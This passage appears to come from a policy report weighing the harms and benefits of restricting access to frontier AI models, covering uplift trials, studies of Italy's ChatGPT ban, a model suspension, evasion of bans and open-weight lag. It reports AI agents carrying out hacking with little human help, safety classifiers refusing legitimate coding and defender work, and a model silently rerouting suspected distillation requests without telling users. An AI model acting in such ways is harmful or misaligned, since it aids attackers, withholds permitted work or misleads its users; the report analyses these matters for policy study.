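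Effects were much larger when the work was done entirely on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on difficult biology questions and programming tasks. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as a 4.16-fold improvement (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure compares odds, not percentages. The study had only 57 participants, and ten of them did all the written and multiple-choice work. It used many of the same models as the laboratory trial, so newer technology probably doesn't explain the gap between the two results. More likely, hands-on work is a separate obstacle that text from a chatbot does little to remove.

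Amazon researchers and outside specialists tested planning, which comes between answering questions and doing laboratory work. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, they report that 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, using either a pre-release model or ordinary internet search. Specialists rated the plans without knowing which had involved the model. They judged some of the model's instruction expert-level in all four fields, but only the radiological plans improved enough to count as material uplift. Amazon then changed the model and its filters, and reports that the new version no longer exceeded the study's thresholds.

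Nobody carried out these plans, so the study used the specialists' ratings as a proxy for success. To count as uplift, an improvement had to be at least 10% of the rating scale and pass a strict statistical test, both when people wrote new plans and when they revised old ones. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend more lenient statistics, because missing a real danger does more harm than raising a false alarm. Amazon's demanding standard gives good reason to believe the radiological finding, but much less reason to conclude that the model was harmless in the other three fields.

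The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, and four new leading models came out while it was under way, according to one of its organisers in a post for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The organiser argues that the result should still lower estimates of the risk in mid-2025, because it surprised most of the specialists and experienced forecasters whom Parry, Williams and colleagues had asked to predict it (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

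That conclusion is reasonable for novices using 2025 chatbots, but it may not hold for agents, which are AI systems that carry out many steps on their own. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes that agents can increasingly run some biological design work themselves and let experts test far more designs than before. Trials with novices cannot measure that benefit to experts, who may be the more dangerous users because they already know how to work in a laboratory.

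### Uplift in hacking

In cybersecurity, researchers have seen how quickly a null result can go out of date. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of 157 people, which AISI commissioned and RAND ran between September 2025 and January 2026. Participants attempted three simulated attacks from start to finish, and half had AI tools such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

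Most differences in completion rates were not statistically significant. On the easiest attack, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 points among people with technical backgrounds. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks with or without AI, so completion rates on those attacks could show little uplift. The models also refused requests from half of the people with AI, so this trial, unlike the laboratory trial, measured uplift with some safeguards in effect.

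RAND published these results on 28 May 2026. Sperisen and colleagues then gave the same challenges to the agent Claude Code, running Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models. With simple instructions that contained no real hacking knowledge, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and the whole set cost less than $20. The capabilities they describe were available in April, so the trial's results were out of date when RAND published them.

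The retest is good evidence about uplift, although it had no novices or comparison group and so was not another uplift trial. A capable chatbot could be of little use to an unskilled person, who had to understand its advice and act on it. If an agent does almost everything itself, the user only has to want to cause harm and be able to install the agent, so testing the agent alone comes close to testing what a novice could do with it. This applies less to biology, where a novice still has to do the physical work.

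A null result should count for less as models improve, because a trial that finds no uplift from a 2025 chatbot cannot rule out uplift from a 2026 agent. A finding of uplift stays relevant for longer, since later models are likely to be at least as capable, although better defences can make it obsolete too. Sperisen and colleagues point out that their challenges had no active defenders, and that AI may also be strengthening defenders.

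### Attempts and damage

Uplift trials assign people a task, so they cannot measure how many people would choose to attempt an attack. In the RAND trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each attack, and Aguirre and colleagues think AI gave them some mixture of basic skills and motivation to continue. If the same happens outside the laboratory, access could raise the number of attempts as well as the success rate.

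Records of real misuse are more direct evidence. Google's threat-intelligence staff have catalogued more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks. Anthropic has described a September 2025 attack in which Claude, with little human help, used freely available hacking tools to break into several networks.

These records are proof that misuse happens, but *h* is hard to calculate from them. Some of the attackers would have gone ahead with other tools, and the September attackers were already using software that anyone could download. The model operated that software for them, and nobody knows how many human hackers the group could otherwise have found to do it. A provider can also see misuse only on its own hosted models, and its count may rise because it has become better at detecting misuse. Aguirre and colleagues recommend a widely accessible database that links AI misuse to malicious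 activity, which would help with some of these problems.

Altered sexual images are an exception. Making and sharing the image does most of the harm, so few steps separate using the model from hurting a victim. Victims and police can also often tell that AI was involved. This is probably why Kapoor and colleagues could reach a firm conclusion about images with the evidence available in early 2024. Analysts have no comparable evidence for biological attacks, which are too rare to study by counting past cases.

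The damage from a successful attack is uncertain too. Sulmeyer (2026) writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* that cyber operations have rarely had broad and lasting effects. Attackers have struggled to predict the effects of their operations and to assemble enough experts for a sophisticated attack at scale. An analyst who relied on this history would assume modest damage per success, but Sulmeyer argues that AI will weaken the pattern, mainly by making expert labour less scarce. His argument is plausible, but it is a forecast, and any estimate of *h* for a major cyberattack depends heavily on whether it is right.

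### Many small increases

Even a perfect measurement of marginal risk depends on what the analyst compares the model with. When Anthropic defended Fable 5, it compared the model with others people could already use. If every developer does this, small increases in risk can add up to a large one that nobody approved.

Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the risk by 10% compared with the one before. After the tenth, the risk is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.59, times its original level, a rise of about 159%, even though each developer could truthfully have said that its own model added only 10%.

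One reply is that a decision about the tenth model can affect only that model. Blocking it would keep the risk at 2.36 times the original level instead of letting it rise to 2.59 times. The restriction would prevent an increase equal to about 24% of the original risk. An official who credited it with preventing the whole 159% increase would overstate its effect almost sevenfold.

The arithmetic is right, but the reply depends on the first nine models remaining available. That is a fair assumption for open-weight models, but providers can still withdraw hosted ones. The same reasoning also allows each company to treat its competitors' releases as unavoidable, even though those competitors may be justifying them in the same way.

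Another reply is that defences improve as well. If defenders cut the risk by 5% after each release, it rises by about 55% over ten releases instead of 159%. This is a reason to track defences along with models, as the fifth step of the framework requires. Better defences don't remove the problem, because someone still has to check that they are keeping up.

The most direct remedy is to compare every new model with a fixed baseline, meaning what people could do at one chosen date or with one chosen set of tools. Kapoor and colleagues allow analysts to measure marginal risk against baselines other than the status quo, including hypothetical ones. Uplift trials already come close to using a fixed baseline. The comparison groups in the laboratory, planning and hacking trials all worked without AI, so a series of such trials would measure the total rise in what people can do since before chatbots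 existed.

A fixed baseline also makes the rise far easier to detect. Suppose that 6.6% of novices succeed without AI, as in the laboratory trial. By the usual approximation, a trial would need about 23,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a single 10% increase at the 5% significance level, but only about 145 in each group to detect the full rise of 159%. The laboratory trial had about half that number, and a rise of 159% falls just inside its confidence interval. Regulators who ask for proof that each new model is more harmful than the last will therefore almost never get it, even if the total increase is large.

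With a fixed baseline, a government could also limit the total risk. If the limit were twice the original level, the first seven models would be allowed, since together they raise the risk to 1.95 times that level, but the eighth would not, since it would raise the risk to 2.14 times. The eighth developer could fairly complain that its model adds the same percentage as each of the others, but any limit on the total affects latecomers this way, and the alternative is to have no limit.

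A fixed baseline, such as a person who has no AI, gradually becomes less useful for judging a restriction on a single model. By late 2026, a would-be attacker who loses access to one model can usually turn to another, so this baseline overstates how much harm the restriction would prevent. Officials deciding whether to restrict one model need to compare it with its nearest available substitute. The fixed baseline suits a rule that covers every model above some level of capability, because such a rule could prevent much more of the total harm that access adds.

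## What is lost when access is restricted?

Access restrictions also take a model away from people who would have used it well. In the sum, *b* is what those people lose per month, compared with using the best alternative still available to them. If a model saves a firm 20 hours a month and the next-best model saves it 18, the firm loses 2 hours a month if it can't use the better model and 20 if it can't use either.

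Most of the evidence on *b* comes from programmers. Many of them work in public on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. GitHub records the time of every change, so researchers can look up what happened when a group of programmers suddenly lost access to a model.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose Italy blocks a chatbot and the output of Italian developers falls from 100 to 95. Something else may have caused the fall, so researchers look at a similar country that kept the chatbot. If French output rises from 100 to 101 over the same weeks, the estimated effect of the block is

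**(95 − 100) − (101 − 100) = −6**

This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the unaffected group from the change in the affected group. It uses the French rise of 1 to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the block.

The method assumes that output in both countries would have changed by the same amount without the block, though they can start at different levels. If a strike would have lowered Italian output to 98 anyway, the block's true effect is −3, half the estimate of −6. Researchers can't check this assumption for the weeks of the block itself, but they can check whether output in the two countries moved together beforehand. They can also run a placebo test, in which they pretend the block happened on another date and see whether an "effect" appears.

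The estimate is also an average over all Italian developers, including those who never used the chatbot. If 30% of developers used it and the rest were unaffected, an average effect of −6 across all developers means an average effect of −20 among users.

### Two studies of Italy's ChatGPT ban

On 31 March 2023, Italy banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and OpenAI cut off users there until 28 April. Two research teams applied difference-in-differences to GitHub records to estimate the effect on developers. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) found no significant change in overall output, but an increase among less experienced developers. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) found that output fell by 6.4%, with the largest losses among less experienced developers.

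| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Sixteen weeks: eight before the ban, four during it, four after it |
| Measure of output | Whether a developer did any productive work on a given day | Weekly number of code changes, proposed changes and new projects |
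| All developers | No significant effect | −6.4% |
| Less experienced | About 8% more likely to be active on a given day | −15.2% |
| More experienced | No significant change in output, but fewer reported problems resolved | No significant change |

Both teams can explain their result for less experienced developers. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT often produced faulty code in 2023 and that novices took a long time to find the errors, so losing it helped them. Bonabi and colleagues suggest that novices relied on it too heavily, or lacked the expertise to keep up their pace without it. Both explanations are plausible, so they don't help much in deciding which estimate is right.

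Bonabi and colleagues also looked at learning and collaboration. Italian developers took up 8.4% fewer new programming languages during the ban, although this result is only weakly significant. After the ban, they reviewed and discussed each other's work 9.6% more than before it. The researchers count this increase as a benefit of access, but reviews and discussion had not fallen significantly during the ban, and it is hard to see why getting the same tool back would raise them above their earlier level.

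### Why the studies disagree

Bonabi and colleagues argue that the other study's four days are too short, because software goes through repeated cycles of design, coding and testing. But their weekly estimates suggest that length is not the main reason the two studies differ. They find a fall of 7.9% in the first week of the ban, which covers nearly the same days as the other study. The estimates for the next two weeks are smaller and not significant, and the fourth is a fall of 7.4%. A longer period gives a more precise average, but it doesn't explain the difference in the first week.

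The comparison countries probably don't explain it either. Both teams used France, and Kreitmeir and Raschky got similar results when they left out each of their three countries in turn. Neither team tried the other's full set.

A more likely reason is that the studies measure output differently. If a developer makes ten changes on a normal day and five on a day during the ban, Kreitmeir and Raschky's main measure counts the developer as active on both days, while the other study records a fall of half. Weekly totals also depend heavily on a few very active people, whose busy or quiet months can move the average. But Kreitmeir and Raschky report roughly the same pattern when they count actions, so the choice of measure explains at most part of the difference.

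The teams also define "less experienced" differently. Kreitmeir and Raschky include everyone who opened a GitHub account in 2017 or later, about half of their sample. Bonabi and colleagues use the newest quarter of accounts. Someone with four years on the site could therefore be a novice in one study and an intermediate developer in the other.

Substitutes can't explain the disagreement, because both teams studied the same ban. They do affect how well the results apply elsewhere, but the papers disagree about which ones were available. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that the rival chatbots Claude and Bard remained accessible. Bonabi and colleagues give later European release dates for both and conclude that developers had no other general-purpose chatbot. The second account is more specific. Both teams agree that GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes code as the user types, was still available.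 Bonabi and colleagues estimate a loss of 5.2% in projects written in languages that Copilot fully supported and 8.5% in projects written in other languages. This difference is consistent with Copilot replacing some uses of ChatGPT, but it is small enough to be due to chance. Some Italians also got around the ban, which would make both studies underestimate the effect of losing ChatGPT completely.

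An earlier version of one of the papers shows how much such choices matter. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) studied about 8,000 developers and counted releases, which are versions of a program packaged for others to use. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a release fell by about 50% in the first two working days and then recovered. Total activity did not change significantly. A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with the larger study, which found no overall effect.

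The later studies' headline results differ, but their 95% intervals overlap. The interval for Kreitmeir and Raschky's overall result runs from about 4% less activity to 9% more, and the interval for the 6.4% fall runs from a fall of about 2% to one of 10%. A fall of around 3% would fit both, if we ignore that the studies measure different things. The ban therefore probably reduced Italian developers' output slightly on average, and whether it hurt or helped novices remains unsettled.

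### From a 2023 chatbot to 2026 agents

In 2023, developers typed questions into ChatGPT and copied the answers into their programs. Agents now write, run and change code, so losing all AI tools would almost certainly set developers back more today than it would have then.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) compared each of over 100,000 GitHub developers who adopted AI tools between 2022 and 2025 with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier. Tools that complete code raised the number of commits, which are saved sets of changes, by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to about 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%.

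The gain shrank at each step towards a finished product. Commits rose by 180%, the number of projects that developers worked on by 50%, and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues' explanation is that people still have to review the code, decide whether to include it and prepare the release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. An elasticity of zero would mean that the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. An elasticity of 0.25 is close to that, so a large amount of extra code adds little without more human attention.

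The study also found that the number of new apps rose overall across four app marketplaces, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not. An official who used the rise in coding activity to measure *b* would overstate the gain in releases sixfold, and might overstate the public benefit by more.

The figures could also be too low as a measure of public benefit. They leave out software that companies write for their own use, and they provide little information about quality. But they could overstate AI's effect, because developers choose when to adopt a tool and may do so just before a busy period. When the researchers applied their method to Docker, a popular programming tool without AI, they found a lasting 23% rise in commits. Even if busy periods caused all of that rise, most of the AI effect would remain.

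The effect of the Italian ban probably shrinks in the same way. About 90% of the activities that Bonabi and colleagues counted were commits, so the loss of finished software was probably smaller than 6.4%.

### The vanishing comparison group

A randomised trial of current tools would avoid the problem of developers choosing when to adopt them. METR started one in August 2025. Developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. METR (2026) reported that the results had become unreliable because too many developers did not want to work without AI.

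Some people declined to take part in METR's study. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One participant completed none of the tasks they were assigned to do without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

A randomised trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers hold back the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a developer has 100 equally long tasks, and AI would save 60% of the time on half of them and 10% on the rest, an average of 35%. If the developer keeps 40 of the tasks that AI helps with most out of the trial, the average saving on the remaining 60 is only about 18%. The randomisation still works for the tasks in the trial, but they no longer represent the developer's work.

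METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers returning from its earlier study and by 4% for new recruits. Both confidence intervals include zero, and METR thinks the true savings are probably larger. In the earlier study, from the first half of 2025, AI made tasks take 19% longer.

The refusals are weak evidence about *b*. A developer who turns down paid work on their own project because it would mean working without AI must expect to lose a lot. But that expectation may be wrong, since METR's earlier study found that developers were poor judges of how much AI sped them up.

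In a trial of an access restriction, the people who would lose most are the hardest to recruit into the group that loses access. A sudden withdrawal avoids this problem because nobody can opt out.

### What the Fable 5 withdrawal cost programmers

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) used the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 to estimate what programmers lost when access was withdrawn. The preprint relies on Claude Code, an agent that can record which model it used. Hua identified 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in the three days before the suspension and compared them with 8,908 who had used Claude Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5.

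During the suspension, Opus 4.8 produced most of the Fable users' labelled work. It scores 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, against 80.0% for Fable 5. Hua measured the share of pull requests (proposed code changes) that developers merged within seven days. Access to Fable 5 raised this share by an estimated 1.4 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.4 to +4.3. Hua found no significant improvement across five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next either.

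Losing the best public model for 19 days appears to have done little damage to everyday programming, at least by this measure. Hua attributes this to developers mostly giving agents tasks that the older model could already do.

But the measure could easily miss a real loss. Developers in both groups had merged over 90% of their pull requests before Fable 5 came out, so the merge rate had little room to rise. In a sample that Hua checked, authors had merged 95% of the accepted changes themselves, so a merge usually shows only that the author was satisfied. The data also don't show how long the work took or how many difficult projects people put off. Only about 7% of the Fable users' pull requests during the suspension were labeled as involving Claude, so the main estimate leaves out most of their work. When Hua included all of it, the estimated benefit of access was smaller still, but Fable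 5 had played little part in that larger body of work.

Once Fable 5 came back, it accounted for only 27% of these developers' labelled pull requests, down from 82% before the suspension. They may not have missed it much, but the drop could also be because Anthropic limited how much subscribers could use the model until 7 July and the new safety classifier interrupted harmless coding requests more often.

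The loss also depends on the task. On *BusinessCaseBench*, a test built from business cases, Fable 5 scored 88.0% and the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 88.4%, according to *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026). A consultant who lost Fable 5 could probably have switched to Sonnet 4.6 without noticing much difference, but a team searching for hidden flaws in an operating system may have had no comparable alternative to Mythos 5.

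A small *b* isn't enough to favour a restriction, because *h* may be small too. If Opus 4.8 is nearly as good as Fable 5 for legitimate users, it may also be nearly as good for attackers. A restriction is most likely to be worthwhile when attackers depend on the restricted model much more than legitimate users do. Evidence about everyday programming can't show whether this is the case.

Researchers could have used the same episode to measure lost security work, because some US organisations regained Mythos 5 several days before others. They could have compared how many serious vulnerabilities each group confirmed and repaired during those days. The estimate would have been rough, because the period was short and the organisations that regained access first may have differed from the others. But it would have covered the work that Anthropic created the restricted programme to support.

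### Delayed releases

Many restrictions delay users' first access to a model rather than take away access they already have. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The companies delayed or withheld 11% of these releases in the EU and 7% in the UK, relative to the United States.

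GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases mainly to regulation, and nine mainly to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. Data protection law seems to have been the main regulatory barrier, especially when companies trained models on personal data. GovAI found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act caused delays, but most of the period it studied came before the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied. The researchers had to infer the reasons from public sources, and companies that dislike a regulation may blame it for delays that have several causes.

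None of these counts measures what people lost. GovAI's most striking case is Claude 3 Opus, which was the highest-ranked model during the 71 days that EU users waited for its web version. That figure shows how long they waited, but not how much they lost each month. Developers in the EU could use the same model through Anthropic's programming interface from the day of the US release, and other people could use rival chatbots. Most users might have lost almost nothing, and a few who needed that particular model might have lost a lot. A researcher could estimate the loss by comparing users in the EU and the US before, during and after the delay, as in the Italian studies.

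The number of delays has generally fallen, and GovAI found none for publicly released models in the first five months of 2026. During those months, though, companies released several models only to selected organisations. A count of late public releases excludes these cases, even though users outside those organisations may wait longer than Europeans waited for Claude 3 Opus.

### Losses that productivity data miss

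GitHub records show the changes developers made, but they provide much less information about requests that a safeguard classifier refused or about work outside programming.

Citing Anthropic's documentation, Hua reports that one in five of Fable 5's runs on the programming benchmark Terminal-Bench 2.1 fell back to Opus 4.8 after a safety refusal. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 by only 1.6 percentage points on that test, compared with 10.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, and Hua thinks the refusals largely explain the small lead. If so, the safety classifier removed much of the benefit of the better model even though it was officially available. Terminal-Bench tasks are unusually hard, so the refusal rate in everyday use is probably different.

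Refusals can prevent security professionals from doing their main work. In Anthropic's test of Opus 5.5, the classifiers stopped most simulated attacks even at the setting for vetted defenders. A hospital's security team that wants to check whether an attack would succeed may get little help, despite having passed the vetting. The harm appears only later, if a criminal finds and exploits the weakness that the team could not test. An evaluator should count that attack once, either as part of the benefit lost to defenders or as harm that the restriction caused.

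There is even less evidence on blocked work in biology. The complaints that followed Fable 5's return don't show how many people were refused or what they did next. A refused student can often find the answer in a textbook within minutes, but a researcher whose agent stops halfway through a long analysis might lose days or drop the idea without telling anyone. Restrictions on dangerous biological materials have also hindered research, which offers a partial comparison.

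Providers could measure part of this loss without weakening their safeguards. They could take a random sample of refused requests, ask specialists to judge which were legitimate, and ask the users who made the legitimate ones whether they had finished the work another way and how long it had taken. The survey would miss people who had stopped asking, but it would give a much better estimate of *b* than the refusal rate alone, which counts a refusal that delays someone by 30 seconds the same as one that ends a project.

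Restrictions can also hinder research on the models themselves. An outside scientist who wants to test whether a safeguard works, or whether a model behaves deceptively, needs access that ordinary users may not have. If the restriction prevents that research, officials lose information they could have used to decide whether to keep the restriction. Monthly output doesn't reflect this loss, which may also make later estimates of *h* and *s* worse.

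Average losses also don't show who is most affected. In Bonabi and colleagues' study, novices accounted for most of the overall fall. A restriction that seems to cause a small loss on average can cause a large one for people with the least expertise or the fewest alternatives.

The same applies to countries. GovAI suggests that US national security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) reports that legal commentators regarded the June directive as the first enforcement of export controls against access to a running AI model. Earlier controls covered chip shipments or transfers of model weights. The paper points out that a provider can't restore access that the law requires it to withdraw.

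A foreign hospital or software company therefore has a reason to prepare for another withdrawal. It may pay for a second provider, avoid tools that depend on a single American model, or choose a weaker model it can run on its own computers. Governments may spend money on domestic models for the same reason. Some of this spending is also sensible insurance against ordinary outages. But the spending caused by the directive can continue for years after officials lift it, so an estimate based only on losses during the 19-day suspension would omit these later costs.

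## Do restrictions reach the people they target, and for how long?

Three terms in the sum depend on how attackers respond to a restriction: the share of harm it prevents (*s*), the number of months it works (*T*) and the lasting value of defences built in the meantime (*d*). Nobody can survey attackers, so most of the evidence comes from ordinary users, how fast rival models improve, and counts of repaired software.

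### Evasion, leakage and substitution

Evasion means getting past the checks and using the restricted model itself, for instance with a false identity, a disguised location or a jailbreak. Leakage means that someone obtains the model, or reproduces much of what it can do, outside the control of the people responsible for it. Someone may steal the weights, or a rival may train its own model on the restricted model's answers, a technique called distillation. Distillation is often legitimate. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) uses "adversarial distillation" to mean large-scale extraction through unauthorised access on behalf of a foreign adversary. Substitution means using a different model instead.

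Evasion lowers *s* from the first day, but a provider can look for evaders and tighten its checks. Leaked weights can end a restriction overnight, since nobody can retrieve the copies. Substitution depends on other developers, so it shortens *T* whatever the provider does. A provider could block every evader and still prevent almost no harm if a rival's model is good enough for the attack.

A count of blocked users is also a poor measure of *s*, because *s* is a share of harm, not of people. Suppose opportunists with little skill make up 95% of would-be attackers but would cause 40% of the added harm, while a few skilled groups would cause the other 60%. A restriction that stops 90% of the opportunists and 20% of the skilled groups stops about 87% of attackers, but *s* is only 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.48.

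### How ordinary users got round bans

Kreitmeir and Raschky looked for signs of evasion during Italy's 2023 ban on ChatGPT. They used trends in other EU countries to estimate how Italians would have behaved without the ban. On its first working day, Google searches about virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points above that estimate. They averaged about 21 points above it over the working week. Google scores searches relative to a country's own peak, so these figures show a jump in interest but not how many people were searching.

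Use of Tor, a network that hides where a user is connecting from, showed a similar pattern. Italians' use of its unlisted entry points, which are harder to block, rose by about 9% on average that week, while use of the standard ones barely changed. Kreitmeir and Raschky had no daily data on VPN use itself and call their evidence tentative. It suggests that some people evaded the ban, but doesn't show what share of ChatGPT users did.

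OpenAI also bars users in several countries, including China and Russia. In *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy tested whether the ban kept scientists in those countries from using ChatGPT. They had ChatGPT polish abstracts written before it existed, then trained a classifier to tell the polished versions from the originals. The polished versions overused words such as "delve". They then ran the classifier on preprints, which are papers posted before formal publication.

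Scientists had used ChatGPT in an estimated 12.6% of preprints by August 2023, and estimated use was 7.7% higher in the restricted countries. False alarms probably don't explain the gap. The classifier used to detect ChatGPT wrongly flagged between 2% and 4.5% of preprints from before its release, and the error rate was not consistently higher for the restricted countries. Chinese chatbots are also an unlikely explanation, because the gap appeared before the first major one opened to the public at the end of August 2023.

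Bao and colleagues conclude that the restriction was ineffective in science, but their evidence shows only that it failed to keep use low. More than 80% of the preprints from restricted countries came from China, where many scientists want help with written English. If 25% of scientists there would have used ChatGPT without the restriction and 15% used it despite the restriction, the restriction prevented 40% of their use, even if scientists elsewhere used ChatGPT less.

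The researchers recognised this problem and compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still higher in the restricted countries. This evidence is better but still depends heavily on how China compares with a few neighbours. Papers also often have authors in several countries, and a co-author with legal access could have done the polishing.

### Whether dangerous users behave the same way

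A scientist who wants to polish an abstract needs access for a few minutes and sends a request that looks like millions of others, while an attacker may need the model for days and send requests that can reveal their purpose. An attacker who evades a location check still has to get past the safeguard classifiers.

The checks have also changed. People needed an internet address and a phone number in a permitted country to open an account for early versions of ChatGPT. The vetted programmes of 2026 require much more, including a government ID in OpenAI's case, so widespread evasion of the old checks is weak evidence of how many people can get past the new ones.

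On the other hand, some attackers have far more money, skill and motivation than the scientists in these studies. Bao and colleagues cite research on digital piracy suggesting that bans can discourage casual users but not necessarily professionals. If AI restrictions work the same way, ordinary users are a poor guide to both groups. A state agency would probably get past a location check more often than the scientists did, and a bored teenager might give up sooner. The studies give good reason to doubt restrictions based only on location, but little reason to doubt those that check identity and use.

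### How far open-weight models lag behind

Even a perfectly enforced restriction stops working once attackers can get an equally useful model elsewhere. The clearest case is an open-weight release. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), a think-tank commentary, cites the researcher Nathan Lambert's estimate that open models trail the best closed ones by six to nine months. Leicht's *Cut Off* gives the same range for "fast followers" such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Anthropic forecast that Mythos-like abilities would spread in six to 12 months.

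If Lambert's range applied to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between October 2026 and January 2027. But his estimate is for open models in general, and even a precisely measured lag in benchmark scores would be only a rough estimate of *T*.

Benchmark averages can hide large differences between skills, so an open model might match a restricted one's average score and still be a poor substitute for an attacker who needs a particular skill. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that one model can replace another for finding vulnerabilities but still be unable to break into a network on its own. A model that is weaker overall can also be an adequate substitute for a specific task. According to Anthropic, several weaker models could already do what Fable 5 did in the Amazon report, so *T* was zero for that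 task.

The largest open-weight models also need expensive hardware and people who can run it, so downloading one isn't enough to use it. For a release such as the Chinese model Kimi K3, Commey counts a user as having access only once they have the hardware and the people as well as the model. This makes *T* longer for an opportunist with a laptop than for a criminal group that can rent a data centre.

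The restriction may also lengthen the lag. Leicht writes that part of the fast followers' success reportedly comes from distillation, which requires more or less unrestricted access to the leading models. If so, a lag measured while those models were on open sale underestimates the lag when they are restricted. Anthropic evidently worries about distillation. According to the Stimson Center, Fable 5 at first passed suspected distillation requests to an older model without telling the user. After AI researchers objected, Anthropic apologised and made the switch visible.

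### RAND's model of falling costs

Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND study, explains why a restriction can weaken even if the rules stay the same and officials keep enforcing them. The argument has five steps:

1. Each actor compares the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it.
2. Once a leading developer has demonstrated the capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads.
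3. As the cost falls, more actors find the capability worth acquiring.
4. The gap therefore widens between the number who want it and the number the authorities are prepared to tolerate.
5. The authorities have to monitor or stop more and more actors, and the burden may eventually exceed what they can sustain.

The second step is consistent with the rising cost of frontier AI development. A restriction covers a fixed level of capability, which soon becomes cheap enough that a determined state can afford to build a model at that level. *Sovereign by necessity* cites an estimate that the cost of the final training run for a leading model has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, but that is the cost of staying at the frontier.

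As an invented example, suppose a capability costs $10 million to reproduce and the cost halves every six months, falling to $625,000 after two years. A control that doubles the cost raises the two-year figure to $1.25 million, which is what the capability would have cost at 18 months without the control. The control therefore delays the fall in cost by six months. Multiplying the cost by *m* delays it by 6 × log₂(*m*) months, so even a tenfold increase adds a delay of only about 20 months.

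Now suppose that five actors would pay $10 million, and that the number willing to pay doubles whenever the cost halves. After two years, 80 actors would pay. Authorities who can monitor 30 actors fall behind after about 15.5 months. The control that doubles the cost delays this by six months, as does doubling the number of actors they can monitor.

Slowing the growth of the burden helps much more. If the authorities could monitor a few cloud-computing companies instead of every customer, the burden might double only once a year, and they would cope for 31 months even without any control on cost. Sytsma recommends investing in this kind of enforcement, whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises.

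The model's least realistic assumption is that cost declines smoothly. When a developer publishes the weights of a capable AI system, the cost of acquiring that capability can drop in a single day from millions of dollars to the price of running the system. *T* may therefore depend more on one developer's decision to publish than on the average rate of decline.

### Which side the delay helps

The RAND study models actors the authorities want to stop, but a restriction also delays many defenders. In Commey's baseline, skilled attackers take 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute for a restricted model, and defenders without early access take 1.43 years. Commey assumes that the chance of finding a substitute stays constant over time, so about 61% of these attackers and 50% of these defenders have one after a year.

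Compared with the restriction, an immediate release to everyone would have meant that an extra 39% of skilled attackers and an extra 50% of defenders had the capability after one year. If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more to defence than to skilled attack. But release also gives nearly all opportunists a capability they would otherwise lack, because they have few other ways to get such a model. On these numbers, the restriction works mainly by stopping opportunists, and much of the harm it does is to defenders who were left off the list.

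Commey's model uses illustrative numbers rather than measurements. He compares four policies, from controlled access to a nearly unrestricted open release, and finds that each is best under some assumptions. How often each policy is best depends strongly on the ranges he allows for the inputs. The model also treats the time attackers wait for access as independent of the time defenders wait, although an open-weight release would give both groups access on the same day.

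The model is more helpful on early access for defenders. Such a head start works only if defenders finish protecting their systems before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders finish at a rate *μ* per year, attackers find substitutes at a rate *λ*, and the release comes after *τ* years, Commey's assumptions give a probability of

**μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))**

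If skilled attackers succeed at his rate of 0.95 a year and defenders need six months on average to make repairs, a six-month head start has a 52% chance of success. With these inputs, extending the head start to a year raises the chance to 64%, but keeping it at six months and halving the repair time raises the chance more, to 74%.

### What Project Glasswing repaired

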